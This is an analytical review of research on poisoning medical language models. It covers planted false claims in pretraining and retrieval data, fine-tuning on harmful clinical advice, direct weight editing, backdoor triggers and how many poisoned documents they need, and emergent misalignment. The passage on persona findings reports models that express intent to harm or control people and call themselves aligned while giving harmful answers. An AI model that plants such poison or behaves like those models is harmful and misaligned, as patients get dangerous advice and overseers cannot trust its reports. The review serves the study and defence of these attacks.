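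The 4.8% is almost certainly in percentage points. If one passage in ten were harmful, detecting a relative rise of 4.8% would take more than 20,000 passages from each model, and the reviewers read hundreds. If the figure is in percentage points, the P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 10 points. Higher poisoning rates also increased harmful output, so the effect at 0.001% is probably real, but it could be twice as large as reported or close to zero. Tangermann's claim in the headline that "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised" goes well beyond this evidence.

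The test also encouraged harmful answers, because six of the ten vaccine openings led towards risks, side effects or safety. The comparison with the clean model is fair if it was given the same openings, but ordinary questions from patients might produce fewer harmful answers. Vaccines are also widely discussed, so this result doesn't test the argument about rare topics.

TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would need 40,000 articles, costing under $100 in total. The estimate assumes a constant poisoning rate as the training set grows, but experiments with backdoors, where 250 documents have been enough, suggest that the absolute number may matter more. An attacker who can edit the model itself doesn't need any articles. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes implanting false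 biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters, which the researchers checked on a set of 1,025 such facts.

On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models did about as well as the clean one. This isn't surprising, because few questions on a benchmark like MedQA, which has 1,273 test questions from medical licensing exams, would touch the attacked topics. Models this small also probably score not far above guessing on such exams, so poisoning couldn't lower their scores much. A test written around the attacked topics might have been better at detecting the poisoning, but a developer wouldn't know which topics to choose.

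### Does the damage survive in a chatbot?

Alber and colleagues used small models trained on a single collection of text, without the modern post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They did try three repairs: telling the model to follow medical evidence, supplying a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuning a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output.

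This is weak evidence that repair doesn't work. As the researchers point out, there is little reason to expect a model without instruction training to follow an instruction. They also tested the first two repairs on the model with 0.001% poisoning, where the extra harm was so small that even removing all of it would have been hard to detect.

Two other studies followed planted beliefs through post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and planted preferences for certain products and wrong answers to factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the finished chatbots still leaned towards the planted answers. (The paper's own result at 0.001% concerns a trigger that makes the model write gibberish, not false beliefs.)

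In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested lower rates on three topics. The one medical topic was whether the Pfizer or the Moderna vaccine is better. They measured how much more often a poisoned model favoured the planted answer than a clean model did, averaged over the three topics.

| Parameters | Poisoning rate | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
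|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before instruction tuning, poisoning at 0.001% shifted the larger model considerably. Most of that shift disappeared after tuning, even though the tuning data was unrelated to the planted claims. With only 20 test sentences per topic, a remaining shift of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Alber and colleagues studied models without instruction tuning, so their figures may overstate the risk from a finished chatbot. However, both studies that tracked planted claims through post-training measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, and neither asked clinicians to read medical advice.

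Newer models can still learn false facts if they are trained on enough of them. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models, with between 0.5 and 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a guessing game that required the same facts, they picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements.

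After training on 500 false statements per fact, a model with 1.5 billion parameters switched from the right capital to the false one in 18 game decisions. In 12 of those cases, it still ranked the right capital above the false one when asked directly. If medical models behave similarly, testing a model on drug facts could fail to reveal that its treatment advice has changed.

Tian and Rizoiu's results also help to explain why benchmarks reveal so little. After one model was trained on false statements about the spleen, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 8.0 percentage points, but it scored only 0.2 points lower than a model trained on true statements about the spleen. Narrow further training caused nearly all of the drop, regardless of whether the statements were true.

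### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes instead of what it has read. Their check uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet: two concepts and the relationship between them. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the model's answer and extracts each medical statement as a triplet.
2. MedCPT, a small language model trained on PubMed searches, finds the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma".
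3. The program looks up the matched triplet. If the graph contains it, the statement passes. If not, it counts as false.
4. For a negative statement, the program reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no triplet linking the two as treatment and disease.
5. The program flags any passage with a false statement in it.

The check flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

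$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.803 \times 0.919}{0.803 + 0.919} = 0.857$$

The check has a high rate of false alarms, which these figures don't show. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, and together the three numbers imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Harmful passages would be much rarer in practice. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch 64 of them but also flag about 520 harmless answers, so only one flag in nine would be correct.

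Many of the errors seem to arise when the program turns prose into triplets. When the researchers skipped that step and used triplets from the graph, some of them altered to be false, the F1 score for single statements rose from about 80% to 99%.

The graph's coverage is another limit, because a true fact that is missing from it counts as false. The main experiments used a graph called BIOS, which has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets that software extracted from PubMed. A larger medical vocabulary, UMLS, did worse because it contained only about 11% of the true relationships in the test and had no link from appendicitis to its standard operation. Facts about a newly approved drug would also be missing. A simple triplet also has no place for a dose, so a tenfold overdose of the right drug could pass.

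NYU Langone, the health system where the study's senior author works, says the check runs on consumer-grade hardware and quotes him as saying it "could provide robust protection". But the tested version depends on GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers. It also raises so many false alarms that it is more like a first filter for human reviewers.

An attacker could also corrupt the graph. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues describe Scorpius, a program that writes a fake abstract linking a chosen drug to a chosen disease. They tested it on a knowledge graph built from about 3.8 million papers. For 71% of the chosen drug–disease pairs, a single fake abstract raised the pair from the top 1,000 in relevance to the top ten. One abstract was probably enough because most such pairs, like other rare topics, have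 few or no genuine papers. If the same false link entered the graph used for the check, the false statement would pass the check.

### An invented disease

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team uploaded two fake studies of bixonimania, a disease they had made up. *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the studies were on a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed, and that the text admitted the entire paper was made up. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes the supposed symptoms as sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time.

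Chatbots repeated claims about the fictitious disease within weeks. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that Microsoft Copilot called it a "rare condition" on 13 April 2024, and that Google's Gemini explained its cause, Perplexity said how common it was, and ChatGPT suggested it to people who asked about eyelid problems.

The timing suggests that Copilot, at least, found bixonimania through live web search. Developers usually collect training text months before they release a model, so a chatbot in use that April is unlikely to have been trained on pages only weeks old. Copilot and Perplexity also search the web before answering. The cause is less clear for Gemini and ChatGPT, and newer models may well have been trained on text about bixonimania, along with the articles that exposed it. Asking the same model with its search switched off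 would show whether its answer depends on search.

The fake studies also fooled people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited them in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted the paper. A developer who collected papers before the retraction could have included the fake disease in a model's training data from the kind of source that Alber and colleagues counted as protected.

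Strictly speaking, a false document that a chatbot finds by searching is not data poisoning, because it leaves the model's parameters alone. The two problems need different responses:

| | False text in training | False text in a search source |
|---|---|---|
| Where the claim is stored | In the model's parameters | In a document the model reads before it answers |
| When it takes effect | After the next training run | As soon as the search finds it |
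| How much it takes | Usually many documents | Possibly one |
| How to remove it | Repair or retrain the model | Delete or block the document |
| What the user can see | Only the answer | Often a link to the source |

Hospitals use retrieval-augmented generation with their own databases. A program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that look up similar medical images and their reports. They added 40 images, less than 1% of the database, each paired with a plausible but wrong report. They had altered the images slightly so that the search was likely to select them for many different patients.

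GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly answered 67.4% of yes-or-no questions about one public set of chest X-rays without retrieval and 89.6% with a clean database. Poisoning the database reduced its accuracy to 77.9%, cancelling about half of the benefit of retrieval. On the X-rays from MIMIC, accuracy hardly changed, from 37.8% to 36.8%, but both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence about the attack's effect.

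Yang and colleagues also note that plainly false reports often fail to mislead the model, because it corrects them using its own medical knowledge. But a model that had learned the same false claim in pretraining would be less likely to reject a document that repeated it.

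## Corrupted examples in the fine-tuning of medical language models

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so each false example makes up a larger share of the data. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning* that hospitals usually have too little clinical data to pretrain a language model, so developers fine-tune an existing one on exam questions or medical records. Ten bad examples make up 1% of a 1,000-example fine-tuning set, whereas the pretraining attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* needed 2,000 false articles to reach 0.001% of the training data.

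Each fine-tuning example also teaches behaviour directly, because it pairs a question $q$ with the desired answer $a$. Developers usually calculate the loss on the answer only, so training makes the model more likely to give $a$ when asked $q$. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably make models behave badly, but training on question-and-answer pairs derived from the same documents did.

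Fine-tuning examples may come from staff notes, contractors who write sample answers, or clinicians who rate a model's replies. An attacker might add incorrect treatment guidelines, to use an example from Zhao and colleagues.

### A different drug in the answer

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tested a simple poisoning attack on BioGPT, a small model pretrained on biomedical text. They first fine-tuned it on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients at Mayo Clinic. They then trained it on answers that an OpenAI model had written to include an inappropriate drug. One answer recommended treating pain with mesna, which protects the bladder during chemotherapy, instead of Tylenol.

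The poisoned models named the planted drugs much more often than clean models did, and their answers scored about as well for fluency and similarity to reference answers. Those scores are poor evidence of safety, because an answer with one wrong drug name shares nearly all its words with the correct one. The measure of the attack's success is also crude, because it counts how often the drug's name appears, whether or not the answer recommends it. Das and colleagues conclude that an attacker could poison a model just by publishing bad data, but they trained the model on the poisoned examples directly and did not test whether published data would end up in its training set.

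### Harmful advice with reasons attached

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in October 2025, covers larger models and more realistic tasks. The researchers took 1,200 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III, had GPT-4 summarise them, and kept 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each note, a language model wrote a normal answer and a harmful one to three questions:

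- **Should the patient have the COVID-19 vaccine?** The harmful answer advised against it and explained how the patient's condition could lead to complications.
- **What is the diagnosis, and which drugs does the patient need?** The harmful answer added ibuprofen and warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together.
- **Which tests does the patient need?** The harmful answer added scans such as ultrasound and MRI, whether or not the patient needed them.

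The researchers fine-tuned three OpenAI models and six models from Meta's Llama family or based on it, all from 2024 or earlier. For each of five of these models, the table shows the share of test patients for whom the model made each recommendation, after training on clean answers and after training on harmful ones.

| Model | Vaccine (clean / poisoned) | Ibuprofen and warfarin (clean / poisoned) | Ultrasound (clean / poisoned) |
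|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 20.4% | 0.5% / 60.2% | 49.5% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 77.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% / 12.9% | 5.5% / 94.5% | 36.3% / 100% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% / 1.5% | 1.5% / 91.0% | 23.9% / 90.6% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 88.6% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 74.1% | 23.9% / 84.6% |

The poisoned models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published articles. Ordinary fine-tuning changed behaviour just as readily. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to 8% of patients before fine-tuning and to 87% after training on clean answers.

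Harmful advice became more common as the researchers increased the share of poisoned examples mixed with clean ones. Recommendations for CT scans and X-rays levelled off once about 75% of the examples were poisoned, while the vaccine and ultrasound attacks kept getting stronger. The attack probably needs such high shares because it has no trigger. Nothing in a patient's note indicates which kind of answer to give, so clean and harmful examples train the model toward conflicting answers. By the counting formula for pretraining, a model trained on 5% harmful answers would give harmful advice about 5% of the time.

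An insider who can slip in a few dozen examples would therefore achieve little this way. The researchers instead had in mind an attacker who fine-tunes a model and passes it on to others, and so can poison the whole training set.

The researchers also gave the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o three standard medical tests:

| Training task | MedQA (clean / poisoned) | MedMCQA (clean / poisoned) | PubMedQA (clean / poisoned) |
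|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 81.9% / 78.9% | 73.6% / 69.9% | 64.3% / 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8% / 80.2% | 73.1% / 71.7% | 67.7% / 61.2% |
| Tests | 80.2% / 81.5% | 72.4% / 72.7% | 61.6% / 64.3% |

They describe the scores as on the same level, which is mostly right. However, the vaccine model's drop on MedMCQA and the drug model's drop on PubMedQA are both more than three standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain them, though differences between training runs could. A hospital with only the poisoned model would have no clean score to compare with, and none of these scores looks alarming by itself.

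Other checks gave mixed results. In Llama-3.3, fine-tuning on poisoned data produced larger weight changes than fine-tuning on clean data, but a hospital would again need a clean model for comparison. Rewording the questions lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o by an average of 43 percentage points, but by only 10 points if the attacker had also trained the model on reworded questions. The paper also reports that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling clean answers from harmful ones. Guessing would get half right, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 caught fewer than 1% of the harmful answers.

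### False answers and false explanations

The harmful answers in that study included reasons, and Xie and colleagues tested whether such reasons matter. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on Chinese medical exam questions. They targeted fever, which came up in 183 of the 3,426 test questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on fever | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
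| None | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 1,300 correct examples with short explanations | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| 125 false answers without explanations, 2,000 correct examples | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| 125 false answers with short explanations, 1,300 correct examples | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| 125 false answers with explanations, 2,600 correct examples | 78.7% | 80.8% |

(In all the poisoned sets shown, the correct examples were about other topics.)

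False answers alone had no effect on fever questions, and neither did swapping the names of diseases, symptoms or organs in the questions. Xie and colleagues argue that a bare answer changes only the link between that question and that answer, while the model learned a huge number of other links in pretraining. A false explanation of how an infection raises body temperature could affect many questions. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) similarly argues that fine-tuning on worked reasoning teaches a model how to think about a problem as well as what to answer, so an attacker can target either.

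The idea is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. The poisoning rate was about 6% in the test without them and 9% in the successful test with them. When more correct examples brought the rate below 5%, poisoning hardly worked even with the false explanations. The drop of 8.2 percentage points is also only 15 questions. A second experiment, on inflammation, gives the finding some support, since 250 poisoned examples lowered accuracy on that topic from 87.0% to 80.6%. Poisoning had no effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the model, which got only about two thirds of the fever questions right before poisoning.

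Xie and colleagues' own figures don't support their further claim that the attack works only if the training set contains no correct examples on the target topic. Such examples helped but didn't cancel the attack. When 200 of the 1,300 correct examples were about fever, outnumbering the poisoned ones, accuracy on fever was 73.8%, still six points below the original model's.

As in Tian and Rizoiu's tests, training on correct examples can do as much damage as training on corrupted ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct examples with very long explanations, its overall accuracy fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, apparently because it lost some of what it had learned earlier. A drop in accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

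### Corrupted feedback

When people rank a model's replies after fine-tuning, a scoring model typically learns to give the preferred reply a higher score $r$ than the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(a_{\text{preferred}}) - r(a_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score well. If someone records the wrong preference, the two replies swap places in the formula and the scoring model learns to score the worse one higher. This is also label flipping, but it is harder to spot because both replies may be genuine and only the recorded choice is false.

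The closest evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini with an automated grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, in separate experiments on health, legal and car advice and on computer code. In many of these experiments, the model also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, even though nobody had shown it a harmful answer to copy. Because the grader rewarded wrong answers consistently, the result is weak evidence about the effect of an insider who submits an occasional false rating.

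### How bad medical advice spreads beyond medicine

Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that a 2025 study first found it in models trained to write insecure code, which went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced it the same year by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Wang and colleagues report that in Turner's experiments, models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers stayed coherent.

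Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers about health, and did the same for several other subjects. They wrote three versions of the answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They asked the models 44 test questions and counted responses that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. In every subject, training on wrong answers produced such responses, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect on average than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss them. Ten of the 44 questions were about health, though, so part of the health model's score may reflect bad medical advice rather than harmful behavior spreading to other subjects.

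One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Learning thousands of wrong answers separately takes many changes to the parameters, whereas making the model more like a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss on all of them at once. That character also behaves badly in other contexts. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

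They also mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the advice was wrong. The internal pattern was already stronger at 5%, when the model still passed the behavioural test. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found noticeable effects outside the trained subject only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. Their paper is weak evidence for a higher threshold, because it contradicts itself on whether 10% to 25% wrong data harms performance. The threshold also depends on how researchers measure misalignment, since the measured rate varies with the judge, the cutoff and the test questions (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

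A small amount of bad advice can be enough to misalign a model when no correct examples dilute it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 300 bad answers, 5% of a set of 5,900, and found roughly as much misalignment as the full set produced. Their data covered cars, careers and education, not medicine.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on equal parts bad medical advice from Turner's data and ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of general questions, and its quality score on open-ended medical questions fell from 93 out of 100 to below 40. Yet its accuracy on MedQA and PubMedQA stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. These multiple-choice exams test whether a model can pick out the right answer, which this model could still do even though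 it had learned to write bad advice.

### How far correct examples undo the damage

Wang and colleagues found that misalignment was easy to reverse. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. They did not report the same test on the model trained on bad health advice.

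Epifano's experiment started with a model trained on bad medical advice. Further training on 1,712 correct medical answers cut the rate of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%, while the same number of ordinary chat examples cut it only to 14.9%. The quality of the model's medical answers improved a great deal but stayed more than ten points below the original model's.

Epifano also tried fixing the data before training. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples lowered the rate only to 26.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 19.5%. So a hospital that deletes the bad examples it finds may gain very little if others remain.

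Some apparent repairs may depend on differences in answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a model trained on risky financial advice recover after about 40 good examples. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They report a similar trend with bad medical advice. Epifano kept answer lengths roughly equal, so that result is less open to this objection.

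A bigger concern is that the bad behaviour may only be hidden. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model had in effect learned an unintended backdoor, triggered by the subject of the bad data. Models trained on insecure code could still misbehave in coding contexts after 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

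Dubiński and colleagues did not test medical advice. If their findings also apply to medical advice, a repaired model could pass a general safety test and still misbehave with patients, so a hospital should test it on questions that resemble its clinical work. Asking the model about itself wouldn't be enough. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some models trained on bad data gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

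### Editing the model instead of its data

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how an attacker can edit a fact in the model file directly. Inside a language model, some layers work like a lookup table. A matrix $W$ multiplies a list of numbers $k$ that represents a subject, such as insulin, and returns another list that represents what the model associates with it. To replace that association with a false one, $v^\star$, the attacker changes the matrix. In simplified form:

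$$W' = W + \frac{(v^\star - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^\star$. For a subject whose vector is at right angles to $k$, the added term is zero, so its association stays the same. This is why an edit can be so narrow, although the vectors of real subjects overlap somewhat.

In the paper's tests, the models still repeated the false facts when the researchers reworded the question, and their general ability to predict text did not change. Editing also worked better than fine-tuning on the same false statements and affected unrelated facts less. Das and colleagues tried a similar method on BioGPT and got less fluent answers than with poisoned examples, so the result may depend on the model.

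An attacker only has to get bad examples into the training set to poison a model, but needs access to the model's parameters to edit it, along with a way to get a hospital to use the altered copy, such as uploading it to a public model site.

The two attacks also call for different checks. Reviewing the training data can't reveal an edit to the model file, because the data is clean, but comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the original developer's would. That comparison doesn't detect poisoning, because a model trained on bad examples is the file its developer meant to release.

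## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Adding clean data weakens an attack if its success depends on the poisoning rate, but not if it depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. In the second case, attacks get no harder as datasets grow. The best evidence suggests that backdoor attacks depend on the absolute number. The rate probably matters more for attacks that insert false medical claims or cause errors in chosen patient groups.

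### 250 documents at four model sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

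The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic's summary of the study shows a rise of about 240 in the smallest model and 400 or more in the others, although the poisoned documents made up the largest share of the smallest model's data.

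A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so for the largest models the poisoning rate was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of text, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data, more than 20 times their share for the 13-billion-parameter model.

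Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. When whole batches were poisoned, the attack needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch.

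Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and this took about the same number of poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 and 100,000. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. But the number did depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" in the paper's title therefore means only that the number barely changes with dataset size. It can still change a lot with the training settings and the behaviour the attacker wants.

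### Why clean data dilutes a false claim but not a trigger

A simplified argument, which goes beyond what Souly and colleagues tested, helps to explain this. In the earlier pneumonia model, the input $s$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is its parameter. If training goes through the data once in batches of $B$ examples, the total change in $v$ is

$$\Delta v = -\frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} (p_i - y_i)$$

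where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_i$ the predicted probability and $y_i$ the label. The sum covers only the $n_p$ poisoned examples, because $s$ is 0 in every clean one. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. Extra clean data makes training longer but leaves $v$ alone. In a real network, clean examples do disturb the parameters that store the backdoor, so some dilution is possible.

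The more accurate text there is on a medical subject, the more false documents an attacker needs. By the counting formula for pretraining, the model repeats a false claim at a rate of $n_f/(n_t+n_f)$, where $n_f$ is the number of documents that make the claim and $n_t$ is the number that give the correct information. To get the model to make a false claim about a drug 20% of the time, an attacker needs 250 false documents if the training data has 1,000 accurate ones on the subject. If the developer collects ten times as much text and finds 10,000 accurate documents, the attacker needs 2,500 false ones.

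The vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues is consistent with this. It used 2,000 false articles, eight times the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed, and its poisoning rate was about six times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest models. Yet harmful content rose by only about five percentage points. The comparison is rough because clinicians' ratings of harm and the perplexity of gibberish are very different measures.

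The argument also applies to their estimate of 40,000 articles for Llama 2, which was trained on about 20 times as much text. If false claims worked like triggers, the same 2,000 articles would be enough. The higher figure seems more plausible, at least for a subject as widely discussed as vaccines. Repeating the attack with the same articles and more clean text would show which figure is right.

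Clean examples also counteract poisoned ones when the trigger occurs naturally in clean data, which may be why the attacks in *Poisoning the Genome* needed a minimum poisoning rate.

### How general quality falls with the poisoning rate

Indiscriminate poisoning has no trigger either, so corrupted text competes with clean text throughout training. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean language models with the same design, amount of text and training schedule. They then compared how well the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law:

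$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed as training went on and as models got larger.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2. A fully trained model is at the lowest point of its loss, and near that point the loss rises with the square of the distance the parameters move. Light poisoning moves them by a distance proportional to the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter.

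Halder and colleagues proved that this prediction can fail for heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Their mathematical model caps the influence of extreme examples. Lowering the cap limits the damage from poison but also discards useful information from rare cases. The best cap gives a smaller exponent, which also depends on the amount of data. For one choice of tail, the exponent is 1 when data is plentiful and 0.5 when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of data. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the poisoning rate removes only about 30% of the damage.

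Each comparison behind the measured power law used a fixed amount of text, so the rate and the absolute number of poisoned examples rose together, and the power law doesn't show which one matters. It also doesn't cover targeted attacks or backdoors, which can leave general quality unchanged.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clean data can even help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed this with poisoned examples that had almost no effect by themselves.

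In one experiment, researchers told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry statistical traces that another copy of the same model picks up in training. A second copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers.

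The effect also occurred in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues added a mark to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training, the mark almost always made the model classify those five digits as 7, with or without extra clean data. The mark worked only 9.8% of the time on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked images of 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%.

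Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can't tell whether the behaviour goes with the task or with the trigger, because the two always appear together. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, resolve the ambiguity. In their simplified model, the strength of the learned backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. (This $a$ is unrelated to the exponent above.) With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with $q = 1$, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples.

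As $n_c$ grows, the last term approaches zero and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The formula therefore agrees with Souly and colleagues' result for large datasets. It also implies that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the attack on Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists.

The results come from small models and artificial tasks, none of them medical, and the effect isn't universal. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small language model, learned the German backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. But if clinical models behave similarly, a hospital that tests one contributor's data by training a model on that data alone could miss a backdoor that appears when the hospital adds the other contributors' data.

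### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after a backdoor is in place, so an attacker also needs the backdoor to survive that training. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining tests, further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

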